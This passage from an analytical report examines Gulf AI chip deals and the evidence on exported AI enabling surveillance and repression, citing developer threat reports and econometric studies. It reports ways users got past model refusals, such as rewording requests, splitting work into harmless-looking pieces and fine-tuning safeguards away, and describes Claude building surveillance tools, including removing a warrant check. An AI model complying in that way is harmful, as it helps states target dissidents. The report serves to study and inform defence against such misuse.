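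The Saudi government has also kept some of the Chinese connections that Washington pressed G42 to give up. Lawfare reported in 2025 that Huawei's cloud business was helping the government build a data platform. In 2024 the venture-capital arm of Aramco, the state oil company, took part in a $400 million investment round in Zhipu, a Chinese company that American agencies later accused of distilling American models. Just Security expects Saudi Arabia to ask for the UAE's new status. If Washington grants that status on the same terms, it will lose a chance to bargain over these connections.

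### Would a government seize a data centre?

In its 2025 analysis of the Gulf deals, Just Security considered whether a host might try to seize the chips if AI became important enough. Governments have seized other foreign-owned assets before. Iran nationalised its British-run oil industry in 1951. Egypt took over the company that ran the Suez Canal in 1956, and several oil producers, including Libya and Iraq, nationalised foreign oil interests in the 1970s.

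These cases ended differently. After Iran's nationalisation, British technicians left and the big oil companies refused to buy Iranian oil, so exports collapsed. Two years later the United States and Britain backed a coup. At Suez, most foreign pilots walked out within two months, but Egypt kept ships moving with its own pilots and new recruits. Britain, France and Israel then invaded, but American pressure forced them to withdraw, and Egypt kept the canal. Most of the seizures of the 1970s lasted, partly because the producing countries had learned to run the fields and buyers badly needed the oil.

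Data centres lose value faster than canals and oilfields. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that AI chips need replacing after three to five years, and only American companies can currently supply the best ones in large numbers. A government that seized today's chips would probably lose access to the next generation.

The threat to stop deliveries is a strong deterrent now, but it will weaken as more chips arrive in the country. If the first phase of Stargate UAE holds about 100,000 chips, as TrendForce's estimate implies, the government would gain less than three months' supply by taking them, at the 2025 agreement's rate of 500,000 a year. The finished 5-gigawatt campus could hold 2.5 million chips, or five years' supply.

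Other kinds of dependence, such as on spare parts and software updates, would cause trouble more slowly. When Meta trained a version of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work about 220 times in 54 days. Even if every fault had destroyed a chip, the cluster would have lost only about 9 per cent of its chips in a year at that rate. An owner without spare parts could run a smaller cluster for a long time by taking parts from broken servers. It could also do without software updates for a while, as the buyers of smuggled chips in China evidently do.

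Losing the American operators would hurt the UAE sooner. Oracle and OpenAI know how their systems work, and the country relies heavily on foreign specialists. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15 per cent of the UAE's AI workforce studied there. But Egypt kept the Suez Canal running after most of its foreign pilots left in 1956, and the UAE might also find replacements. G42 has its own engineers, and China might offer to send more.

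A government that wanted the chips for a single large project might not need them for long. The first phase of Stargate UAE could complete a training run at the 2025 regulatory threshold in about a week, and the cluster planned for early 2028 could do more than 30 times that much training in a month. The prospect of losing access to spare parts and later chips is therefore a good deterrent if the government wants a lasting AI industry, but a much weaker one if it believes a single model would be decisive. It would still need the researchers and data to train that model.

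Splitting the chips between several companies and sites would make them harder to combine quickly. Ownership also matters. If G42 owns the chips at Stargate UAE, as Epoch thinks likely, the Emirati government could have G42 end the lease or demand a larger share of the computing time, without having to seize chips from an American company.

An open seizure seems unlikely while the UAE wants more American chips, investment and military protection. The 2026 war with Iran, which brought attacks on data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, has made that protection more valuable. A gradual renegotiation seems more plausible and has a precedent in Abu Dhabi. In the 1970s its state oil company took 60 per cent of the main onshore oil concession by agreement. The foreign companies stayed because their remaining 40 per cent was still worth having.

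## How exported AI is used for surveillance and repression

A government that wants to use AI against its own people can buy the technology as an ordinary customer, or hire a contractor who has bought it, without having to seize a data centre or steal a model. How much of this the exporter can notice or prevent depends largely on which part of the surveillance system it supplied.

### From collecting data to making an arrest

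A full surveillance system gathers information about people, identifies them, combines different agencies' records, picks out individuals, and passes their names to police, courts or censors.

| Stage | What older AI does | What language models add | What an exporter may supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting images, messages and records | Reads number plates, turns speech into text | Write the collection software, translate posts | Cameras, storage, cloud service |
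| Identifying people | Matches faces, voices and fingerprints | Link accounts through contacts and personal details | Chips, recognition software |
| Joining databases | Matches records that share a name or number | Pull facts out of free text and summarise a whole file | Servers, database software, cloud service |
| Flagging individuals | Scores people on fixed factors | Judge the political meaning of what someone wrote | Chips, access to a model, finished policing software |
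| Acting on the flags | Ranks cases, blocks known banned content | Draft reports, messages to targets and sentencing recommendations | Access to a model, finished court or censorship software |

Face recognition is typical of the older kind of surveillance AI. The program turns each picture into a list of numbers, designed so that pictures of the same person give similar lists. It compares the list from a street camera with those in a police database and reports a match if the difference is below a chosen threshold. A higher threshold finds more of the people the police want, but also more strangers who resemble them.

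*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), distinguishes older programs, which label data, from newer models that also produce text, images and code. An older program could find every message containing the word "protest", but an officer had to read them to learn which ones called for a protest. A language model can read them all and pick those out, in many languages, though it will misjudge some.

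A company that sells access to a model can examine the customer's questions and stop answering them. A cloud provider can see how much storage and computing a customer uses, but it has often promised not to look at the data. A chipmaker normally can't see how its chips are used after delivery, and the same chip can be used for both film recommendations and facial recognition.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

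Suppose a government scans one million people to find 100 targets. Its system flags 99 per cent of the targets (its sensitivity) and 1 per cent of everyone else (its false alarm rate).

Targets flagged: 100 × 0.99 = 99

Others flagged: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Fewer than 1 per cent of the people the system flags are targets, although the seller could fairly call it 99 per cent accurate. This happens because targets are rare, and screening employees for foreign agents has the same problem.

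A police force that had to justify each arrest would check the flagged people before arresting them. At an hour per person, the checks would keep about six officers busy for a year. A language model could do a first check of all the files for about $150, assuming 5,000 tokens per file and a hypothetical price of $3 per million tokens. If this check had the same error rates as the original flagging and made its mistakes independently, it would leave about 98 targets and 100 other people flagged. In practice, a model working from the same faulty records would repeat many of the same mistakes.

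A repressive state may not bother to check. If it detains everyone the system flags, it locks up 101 innocent people for each target. It will find that worthwhile if it considers missing one target more than 101 times as bad as detaining one innocent person. Wrongful arrests can harm a democratic government through courts, newspapers and elections, but they do much less harm to a government that controls all three. Such a government may even benefit from the fear these arrests cause, because people who don't know what will get them flagged avoid anything that might.

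Police in Xinjiang, the region of western China where most Uyghurs live, used a system like this called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025) presents an Associated Press (AP) investigation that covers the platform. The software combined police data into files on much of the region's population and tagged people with labels such as "studied abroad". In one week of 2017 it flagged 24,412 people as suspicious, and police detained most of them. According to an official bulletin in the China Cables, documents leaked in 2019, the authorities sent 15,683 people to camps and placed 706 under criminal detention.

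The software was known to make errors. Engineers at the company that made it rushed to fix a bug that had put hundreds of people in the high-risk category. But officials set arrest quotas and told officers that "computers cannot lie". Nureli Abliz, an engineer who worked for the Xinjiang government at the time, told AP that his superiors "thought it better to grab thousands of innocents" than miss one criminal.

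### American technology in Chinese policing

Landasoft, the company behind the IJOP software, had sold IBM's i2, a program that police use to find connections between people. Leaked emails indicate that Landasoft copied i2 for its own product. IBM says it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014 and has no record of anyone selling i2 to Xinjiang's police. If the emails are right, a reseller stole an American company's intellectual property, and the police then used the copy to round people up.

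AP based its investigation on tens of thousands of leaked emails and databases, confidential government and company documents, thousands of procurement records and more than 100 interviews. It found that American companies had sold billions of dollars' worth of technology to Chinese police, government bodies and surveillance companies over 25 years:

- IBM worked with Huadi, a state-owned defence contractor, on the main national policing system from 2009.
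- Nvidia and Intel helped China's three biggest surveillance companies add AI to their cameras, until American sanctions stopped them.
- Oracle, Microsoft and VMware supplied server, database or cloud software that ran in Xinjiang's police systems.
- Dell and a Chinese partner advertised a laptop with "all-race recognition" in 2019.

IBM and the other companies that responded to AP said they had obeyed American law. IBM said its dealings with Chinese agencies were old and that it could not control any present misuse. Nvidia said it does not work with police in China and no longer has links with two surveillance companies it had once promoted. The documents are good evidence of who sold what, but they don't establish that the sales were illegal. Raj Bhala, a trade-law professor, told AP that such sales might or might not be violations.

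The sales probably made a large difference at first. Valentin Weber, who has studied Chinese police technology, told AP that China's own capability had been "close to zero", and engineers said Xinjiang's police couldn't replace the foreign software. Sales fell sharply from 2019, and Chinese companies have since built on the American systems and replaced some of them. Procurement records from 2025 still show Nvidia and Intel chips in important police systems, but they don't show how much worse those systems would be with Chinese chips.

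The cost of watching people has also fallen much faster than the cost of stopping them. AP reported on a farming family in Jiangsu who had tried about 20 times to take a complaint about seized land to Beijing. Police used cameras and databases to track where the family was going, but officers still had to intercept them each time. According to the criminal charges against the family, the interceptions had cost about $37,000.

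Ryan and colleagues describe how AI has spread through Chinese courts and prisons, mostly in systems built by Chinese companies. In Shanghai, prosecutors use software that reviews evidence and recommends sentences. Prosecutors officially make the decisions, but to drop a case the software recommends prosecuting, they have to explain why and fill in an approval form, which makes it much easier to agree with the software.

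An older Shanghai system, known as 206, helps officials decide whom to arrest or release. Two academics with inside access found that it weighed more than 50 factors, including a suspect's job, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants what the system recommended, but not the data behind the recommendation or how accurate it was. Defendants have little chance of challenging such a system in China, where courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024.

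Prisons and censors use AI as well. The prison authority in Fujian province says it is using DeepSeek to map prisoners' characteristics, communications and family backgrounds. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell censorship software to smaller companies, which are legally required to police what their users post. Ryan and colleagues also reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for censors and concluded that companies still need people to judge politically difficult cases.

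ASPI drew much of this from procurement notices, company filings and official announcements. These are better evidence of what agencies buy than of how well it works, since officials have reason to praise AI systems they have just bought. The Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against authoritarian governments, funded the study, but the study's conclusions are measured. Ryan and colleagues write that generative AI is still at an early stage in China's city-wide surveillance platforms, and that AI in the justice system worsens existing threats rather than creating new ones.

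### Security agencies with chatbot accounts

The best evidence for 2026 comes from American developers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes surveillance operations that the company found on its service between January and July.

| User, according to Anthropic | What the user did with Claude | What limited it, or didn't |
|---|---|---|
| A consultant for Mali's state intelligence service | Built a platform to monitor about 25 million SIM cards | The platform survived the ban |
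| Two units linked to Iranian security forces | Built spying tools and analysed 155,216 tweets, picking out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts | Claude refused open profiling requests but helped with many of the tools |
| A Chinese religious-affairs intelligence office | Wrote files on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures | Anthropic banned the accounts |
| Users linked to Chinese city police and state security | Wrote daily briefings on dissidents and sought the route of a protest march in Vancouver | Claude refused one request, then complied after rewording |
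| A probable contractor for Chinese state security | Tried to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria | Claude refused to help with covert interrogation |

With AI, these operations needed far less skilled labour. The person recruiting in Syria knew no Arabic, so Claude wrote the messages in the local dialect and translated the replies. The Chinese religious-affairs office once needed many teams of analysts, but now produces thousands of investigations a month from a single office with an AI assistant. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that AI is making surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target.

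The Malian platform, Lakana 360, came closest to a complete surveillance system. It collects call records, text messages and voice traffic from all three national mobile networks, identifies people by voice when they change SIM cards, infers secret meetings, and checks people against the national biometric register. A language model then writes a file on any phone number an officer enters. The consultant had Claude remove the warrant requirement from that part of the system. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting journalists and opposition figures, so the files would likely be used to target such people.

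Claude designed and wrote the software, but the finished platform uses other models, which run on the agency's own computers. So banning the consultant stopped the design work but did not shut down the platform.

OpenAI has found similar activity, though often at an earlier stage. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes users, probably in China, who debugged code for a tool to search Western social media for calls to protest. In their sales material, they claimed that the tool's findings had reached Chinese embassies. According to the code, the tool ran on Llama, Meta's open-weight model, so OpenAI could not see whether anyone had used it. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user who asked for help with a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn when "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs were travelling. OpenAI could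 not confirm that anyone had built the system.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The user also said that 300 people did such work in one province, that they had experimented with DeepSeek and Qwen models, and that operators had posed as American immigration officials to frighten a dissident. OpenAI found posts matching several of these claims, but most of the posts against Takaichi had attracted almost no attention.

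Both companies draw on private logs and have reasons to look vigilant. Anthropic also says it chose notable cases rather than typical ones, and some of its attributions are tentative. For example, it has only low confidence that the user recruiting in Syria was a contractor rather than a state employee. But the accounts are more believable because the companies describe specific requests and admit where their own safeguards failed.

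Most of these cases are not exports in the ordinary sense, because neither company sells its service in China or Iran. They are better evidence of how security agencies use a frontier developer's models once they get access than of how often approved customers abuse them. All the surveillance cases with Anthropic's models involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus rather than the more capable Fable and Mythos, so withholding only the most capable models would not have prevented them.

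In *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (2026), Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen of Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that investigates digital spying, analysed what Anthropic's cases mean for exiles and emigrants. According to *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), a summary of their commentary, they noted that Anthropic had not shown that any of the reconnaissance in those cases led to a physical attack. Establishing whether AI increases repression overall would require statistical comparisons between places rather than a collection of cases.

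There is much less evidence on exported chips. None of the developers' reports traces a surveillance system to a particular shipment of chips, and the procurement records that AP collected in 2025 remain the most direct public evidence. Evidence would likely be scarce even if misuse were common, because nobody outside the buyer's data centre can see what the chips are doing.

### Dissidents in the UAE and Saudi Arabia

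The Gulf states buying the most American AI were spying on their critics long before they had it. In 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human-rights activist, received text messages with links that would have installed Pegasus, a phone-hacking program from the Israeli company NSO Group. He sent them to Citizen Lab, which identified the program. In 2018 an Emirati court sentenced him to ten years in prison for what he wrote online.

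The UAE also imported expertise. In 2019 Reuters revealed that former American intelligence staff had helped an Emirati programme hack the phones of activists, journalists and foreign officials. Three of the former staff agreed in 2021 to pay about $1.7 million to settle American charges of hacking and of breaking export controls by providing military-type services without a licence. In December 2019 The New York Times reported that American officials believed the Emirati government was tracking users of ToTok, a popular messaging app. AP then linked the app to G42 through company records. ToTok's developers denied that it was a spying tool.

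Saudi Arabia has used similar methods, including recruiting agents inside Twitter. In 2018 Citizen Lab concluded that a Saudi-linked operator had infected the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a dissident in Canada who was in contact with the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Saudi agents murdered Khashoggi that October. In 2023 a Saudi court sentenced a retired teacher, Mohammed al-Ghamdi, to death over posts and videos that hardly anyone had seen. A court later reduced the sentence to 30 years in prison.

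None of these cases depended on AI chips or language models, but they are evidence of what the two governments are willing to do, and they suggest where AI would help. Somebody has to read the messages on a hacked phone, which may go back years, and a government that punishes people with a handful of followers has to search an enormous number of accounts for them. Language models greatly reduce the labor both jobs require.

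In the most direct Gulf case involving a frontier model, a Claude user targeted people abroad. Anthropic linked the user's account with high confidence to UAE government officials. The user ran about 300 fake social media accounts, compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on prominent journalists, and gathered material against UN experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan. The user also wrote testimony for two supposedly independent witnesses to give at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic could not confirm that the testimony or the files reached anyone.

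In June 2026 Anthropic also banned a user who was building a commercial system to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. It connected the work to S2T, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company. The system wrote briefings in formal Arabic and broke down opinion by Gulf nationality, so Anthropic thinks the intended customers were probably in the Gulf, but it did not name any government that had bought the system.

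### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

Democratic governments can also use exported AI for mass surveillance, especially of people who can't vote them out. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store phone calls recorded through mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. ChannelNews' *Microsoft Cuts Israeli Defence Services Over Gaza Surveillance* identifies the unit as Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence service, and puts the number of calls in the millions. Israel holds competitive elections, but most of the people whose calls the unit reportedly recorded can't vote in them.

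Microsoft (2025) hired the law firm Covington & Burling to review the allegations and said that its standard terms prohibit the alleged use. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Smith (2025), announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had cut off some of the cloud storage and AI services it sold to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith wrote that the review had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. ChannelNews wrote that Microsoft had found evidence of mass surveillance, but Smith did not say this.

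Microsoft never looked at the stored data because it had promised customers not to. Its reviewers read the company's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, and Smith thanked The Guardian for reporting that drew on sources with information Microsoft could not access. A cloud provider can therefore host a mass-surveillance archive without knowing it until a newspaper reports it. Letting providers search customers' files would catch more abuse but also expose the files of hospitals, law firms and dissidents who use the same service.

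Once Microsoft decided to act, it could cut off the services immediately because it controlled the machines, but it could not make the customer delete the recordings. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, and that sources expected the data to go to Amazon's cloud. EFF, an American digital-rights group, welcomed Microsoft's decision and said neither Google nor Amazon had given the group a substantive answer about how they were keeping their human-rights promises.

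### Usage policies, export licences and refusals

Exporters and their governments have three main ways to prevent exported AI from being used for surveillance and repression. A company can forbid these uses in its terms of service, a government can attach human-rights conditions to an export licence, and a developer can train its model to refuse such requests.

| Control | While the exporter runs the service | Once the customer holds the chips | Once the customer holds the weights |
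|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The provider can investigate and close the account | The seller can't see the use, but can refuse support and later orders | The developer can't see the use or switch off the model |
| Human-rights condition in a licence | The government can require checks on customers | Inspectors can count the chips but can't easily tell what they compute | The government can punish the exporter but can't recall a copy |
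| Refusal by the model | It blocks some harmful requests | The customer can run a different model | The customer can train the refusals away |

Anthropic's policy forbids surveillance and profiling without consent, and the company enforces it by looking for suspicious patterns and banning accounts. But a banned state agency can easily switch to another model. Klein told Axios that some users had moved to open-source models when Anthropic's safeguards became too much trouble.

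Refusals work best against requests that are openly harmful. An Iranian user who was building spyware made ten such requests, and Claude refused nine. It did less well when the user broke the work into small pieces that looked like ordinary web development. A database form or browser extension may look similar whether it is for a shop or a secret police force. A request may also be partly acceptable. In OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026), a user asked for a system to watch "key persons" on social media, and ChatGPT gave general advice on storing the data but not on collecting it.

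Users can also get around a model's refusal by rewording the request. Claude refused to produce a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese state's term for suppressing unrest. The user reworded the request and obtained guidance that named ten private citizens for interception, coercive questioning or close monitoring. Someone who holds a model's weights can instead train the safeguards away. In 2023 Qi and colleagues removed most of the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 by training it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. They used OpenAI's own training service, where OpenAI could have screened the examples, but a developer can't screen training done by someone who holds the weights.

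Human-rights conditions are older than either of the other controls. After the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, Congress banned exports of crime-control equipment to China. Experts told AP that the ban doesn't account for newer technologies or for general-purpose products that police can use, so it leaves out much of a modern surveillance system. In 2020 BIS widened its policy so that officials consider human rights when reviewing export applications for most controlled goods, including chips.

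That review can happen only if the exporter has to apply, and exporters no longer have to for AI chips going to Emirati government agencies. The conditions the Commerce Department announced for the 2025 sales to G42 and Humain concerned security and reporting. A condition against repression would also be harder to check than one against resale, because an inspector can detect a missing server far more easily than an unlawful search of a database.

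The US government can also blacklist a company for abuses. In October 2019 it put 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List over the repression in Xinjiang, including iFlyTek, the developer of Shanghai's 206 system. The listing made it harder for American companies to supply iFlyTek, but it didn't end iFlyTek's surveillance business. Five years after the listing, according to Ryan and colleagues, 89 Chinese judicial bodies were using the company's language model.

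Pundyk and colleagues suggest that AI companies look for suspicious combinations of requests instead of obvious keywords. A user who monitors a community, locates its members, infers their politics and looks for their weaknesses is probably planning to put pressure on them, even if each request looks harmless. They also want companies to warn the communities that users have targeted. Apple and Google already warn their own customers about state hacking, but people under surveillance may never have used the AI company's product. The company would have to reach them through community groups and in their own languages.

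Catching a project early matters most when the customer is using the model to build something. Anthropic banned the S2T user while the system was still a pilot, and found no evidence that anyone had used its later stages against real people. In Mali, Anthropic acted after the intelligence service had working software and its own model to run it.

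## Whether access to AI measurably increases repression

To measure how much repression an export adds, researchers must estimate what the government would have done without the technology. Nobody can observe that, so they compare places or periods.

Simply comparing countries that buy surveillance AI with those that don't would be misleading, because repressive governments are more eager to buy it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 of 50 repressive governments and 10 of 50 free ones buy it, and that the purchase changes nothing. Four-fifths of the buyers would still be repressive, compared with one-fifth of the non-buyers. Comparing cities can also mislead. If police buy cameras in response to protests, the cities with the most unrest will have the most cameras, and a technology that suppresses protest may appear to cause it.

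The studies that deal best with this problem compare Chinese local governments, which answer to the same regime but bought surveillance technology at different times and in different amounts.

### Face recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used a global database of news reports to count 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They also searched almost three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found about 28,000 in which police and other security agencies bought from makers of face-recognition software.

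To test whether unrest leads police to buy more of this technology, they estimated the following regression:

AI(i, t+1) = β × Unrest(i, t) + α(t) + γ(i) + δ(t) × X(i) + ε(i, t)

Here i is a prefecture, usually a city and the area around it, and t is a quarter of a year. The left side is the amount of face recognition that the prefecture's security agencies buy in the following quarter. The term γ(i) accounts for lasting differences between prefectures, such as a police force that always spends heavily, and α(t) accounts for changes across the whole country, such as falling prices. X(i) stands for local income, population and tax revenue, whose influence can vary from quarter to quarter, and ε(i, t) is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient β measures how much more the agencies buy after a quarter with more unrest than usual for that place and time.

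The estimate of β was about 0.20, which means that when unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely a quantity varies), police purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations. That is about 0.7 more contracts for about 18 more reported events in a quarter, or roughly one more contract for every 27 more events. The average prefecture has only two or three events a quarter, so although police clearly respond to unrest, ordinary unrest accounts for only a small part of what they buy.

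Something else, such as a wave of factory closures, might cause both the protests and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which influences whether people protest but which police cannot control. They used a statistical procedure to choose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures and their combinations. Weather alone predicted unrest poorly, so they also included whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day, because a thunderstorm makes more difference when people want to protest. They then measured how police purchases responded to the predicted unrest.

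This method gave a larger effect, of 0.35 to 0.38. But it splits the data at random, and the median over 100 splits was 0.24, which is probably the better figure. The method also assumes that weather affects police purchases only through unrest. Storms can also affect purchases by damaging the local economy, although allowing for income and tax revenue hardly changed the result.

For exports, it matters more whether the technology then reduced protest. The researchers tested this with a second regression:

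Unrest(i, t) = β₁ × Stock(i, t−1) + β₂ × Weather(i, t) + β₃ × Weather(i, t) × Stock(i, t−1) + the same controls

Weather is now the amount of unrest expected from the conditions, and Stock is all the face recognition that the prefecture's security agencies had bought by the previous quarter. If β₃ is negative, the same conditions produce less unrest where police have more AI. In a prefecture with an average stock, a one-standard-deviation increase in expected unrest raised actual unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation higher, the increase was 0.69, or about a quarter less. The reduction was more than half where police had bought AI and high-resolution cameras together, but cameras alone had no clear effect. AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools also had no clear effect, which suggests that the result does not simply reflect richer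 or better-run local governments.

The evidence that AI suppresses protest is weaker than the evidence that protest leads police to buy AI. In two of the four versions of the second regression, β₃ narrowly misses the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. Although the weather is close to random, the stock of police AI is not, and a force that bought more AI may also have recruited more informers. The researchers found that past unrest, police hiring and the career incentives of local leaders did not explain the result, but they could not check everything else a police force does.

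Less unrest is also only an indirect measure of repression. Police may have arrested the organisers, or people may have stayed at home out of fear. After buying AI, police forces hired fewer officers and gave a larger share of new recruits desk jobs, so they probably did use the systems.

The purchases also strengthened the suppliers, because a police contract brings a company money and often access to large government datasets. In the two years after its first security contract in a restive prefecture, a company produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. About five of these were for commercial customers. Such companies were also 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies whose first contract in a similarly restive place came from another public body. This is a large effect, since only about 1 per cent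 of companies with such security contracts exported at all. The researchers found no sign that other AI companies produced less as a result.

### Arrests and welfare spending

In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) measured repression more directly, through police budgets and political prisoners. Xu theorizes that a dictator who can't tell determined opponents from mildly discontented citizens has to keep everyone content with welfare and public services. Once surveillance identifies the determined opponents, arresting them is cheaper. Better surveillance should therefore lead to more arrests and slower growth in welfare spending.

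Xu tested this on about 3,000 Chinese counties, using a police programme called the Golden Shield. Its first phase linked population databases, identity checks at hotels and stations, and tools for monitoring the internet. The second phase added networks of street cameras. Counties completed these systems at different times, so Xu could use a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = change in counties with the system − change in counties without it

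Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that affected all counties alike, such as a national crackdown. The method works if the two groups' figures would have changed in the same way without the systems, and they had moved almost in parallel before the systems arrived.

After the first phase, spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose by 3.6 to 11.6 per cent more in counties that had completed the system. The range comes from two statistical models that tend to err in opposite directions. Welfare spending grew by about 31 million yuan less per county, and security spending by about 29 million yuan more. This fits the theory, although the data end in 2007, only two years after the first phase ended.

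After the second phase, counties with the new cameras each had about 0.095 more recorded political prisoners a year, which is almost three-quarters of the average for all counties (0.13). The increase is small in total, at about 63 recorded prisoners a year across all 660 pilot counties, but the records were compiled by human-rights groups and probably miss many people. An increase remained when Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, but in one of the two models it was only half as large.

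By 2017 the gap in arrests between the two groups had closed. Xu suggests that police may already have arrested most active dissidents, or that people had learned to hide from surveillance, but could not tell which from the data. Econometricians have since shown that comparing places that adopt something in waves can give misleading averages if its effect grows or fades over time, as this one apparently did.

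Surveillance may also make people more obedient without any arrests. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that constant monitoring in China makes citizens police themselves and each other, but that the effect weakens as people get used to being monitored and reassess the risk of disobeying. If they are right, a study that covers only the first few years of a system could overstate its lasting effect.

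The Golden Shield is relevant to American exports because it used networking equipment from Cisco, which Chinese political prisoners have sued. But it consisted mostly of databases, identity checks and cameras, with face recognition added later. Xu's results are therefore evidence about digital surveillance in general, and AI's contribution could be larger or smaller.

### Who buys surveillance AI, and from whom

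Outside China, researchers have less detailed data. *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* (Feldstein, 2022) found that at least 97 of 179 countries used AI for public surveillance. Of these, 78 used face recognition in public places, 69 used AI for policing, 64 had "smart city" or "safe city" platforms, and 38 monitored social media. The index does not separate lawful from unlawful uses, so a country where police need a warrant for each search counts the same as one where police use the system to hunt dissidents. It therefore measures how far the technology has spread rather than how much harm it does.

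In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) also examined who sold to whom and when. They started from the sources behind the 2019 edition of Feldstein's index, then searched company websites and news reports for more sales. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, involving 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. Most of their analysis covers the 100 largest economies. They classed 52 as autocracies or weak democracies and 48 as mature democracies, using a standard score of political systems.

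Autocracies and weak democracies are about as likely to import surveillance AI as comparable mature democracies, contrary to the common idea that autocracies buy far more of it. Mature democracies averaged 18 import deals each, and the other countries between eight and nine. Because mature democracies are richer, the researchers adjusted for the size of each economy and its distance from the seller, and compared surveillance AI with other advanced technologies, such as robotics. An autocracy or weak democracy was 3.8 percentage points less likely than a similar mature democracy to import another advanced technology from a given country. For surveillance AI, the gap was only about half a point. Autocracies and weak democracies are therefore unusually likely to buy surveillance AI given how little other advanced technology they import.

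The choice of supplier differs much more. In the table, the uncertainty after each estimate is one standard error. Researchers usually consider an effect well established if it is at least about twice its standard error.

| | Chinese exports | American exports |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with the 100 largest economies | 238 | 211 |
| Countries supplied | 83 | 57 |
| Tilt towards autocracies and weak democracies, relative to other advanced technologies | 22 points (±10) | −1.5 points (±8) |
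| Sales to these countries in years of unrest | 7 to 10 points more likely | No clear rise |
| Change in their election quality after imports in years of unrest | −0.56 (±0.21) | −0.67 (±0.36) |

Chinese foreign aid does not seem to explain China's tilt towards these countries, since countries that received more of it were no more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI. American companies' refusal to sell does not seem to explain it either. Only three of the 23 American companies in the data had announced limits on such sales, and American exports leaned more towards mature democracies before the first of those announcements, in 2018.

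The rise in years of unrest corresponds to a one-standard-deviation increase in unrest. Autocracies and weak democracies did not buy more from China in the years before unrest, and mature democracies did not buy more in response to it. This timing suggests that the governments bought the technology to deal with protest. But the simplest version of the estimate, 7 points, falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the higher estimates only just reach it.

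The last row of the table matters most for American exports. The researchers rated elections by whether the opposition could run freely, the media were fair, the vote was peaceful and monitors attended. They then compared the mid-2000s with about 2020. Election quality declined more in countries that imported more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest. The decline was about as large for American imports, though the estimate is less certain. Countries that buy from American suppliers therefore won't necessarily use the technology differently from those that buy from Chinese ones.

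Each of these comparisons covers only 46 countries, and Beraja and colleagues do not claim that the imports caused the decline. A government that intends to rig an election may buy cameras as part of the same plan. Beraja and colleagues also found that only one of 21 countries with high imports from China during unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 with low imports. If the six transitions had been distributed at random among these countries, the high-import group would have had one or none about 11 per cent of the time, so the difference could be due to chance.

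The data on deals come largely from announcements, so secret sales are missing. American companies may be less willing than Chinese ones to publicise sales to autocrats, although comparing China with exporters other than the United States gave much the same results. The researchers knew the price of only about 5 per cent of the deals, so they mostly studied whether a country bought anything rather than how much.

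### Whether institutions matter more than tools

Some of this evidence supports the view that a country's institutions determine whether surveillance leads to repression. Mature democracies that imported Chinese surveillance AI showed no consistent decline in the quality of their elections. In *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance*, Feldstein (2022) counts 52 of the 97 countries with such systems as democracies, and reports a strong relationship between restrictions on political liberties and later abuse of surveillance technology.

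Some buyers also get little from the technology. Lahore, in Pakistan, installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, but crime in the surrounding province stayed flat or rose over the next several years. A smart-city project in Kenya had barely started after 13 years. People Feldstein interviewed in the Philippines described their government's Chinese system as "security theater", meant to intimidate but with little effect on public safety. These examples mostly concern crime and delays rather than repression, and a camera network that fails to reduce crime may still frighten protesters. But they show that signing a contract does not guarantee a working surveillance system. Feldstein quotes the political scientist Sheena Greitens, who called rigorous evidence on the effects of Chinese surveillance platforms outside China "thin to nonexistent".

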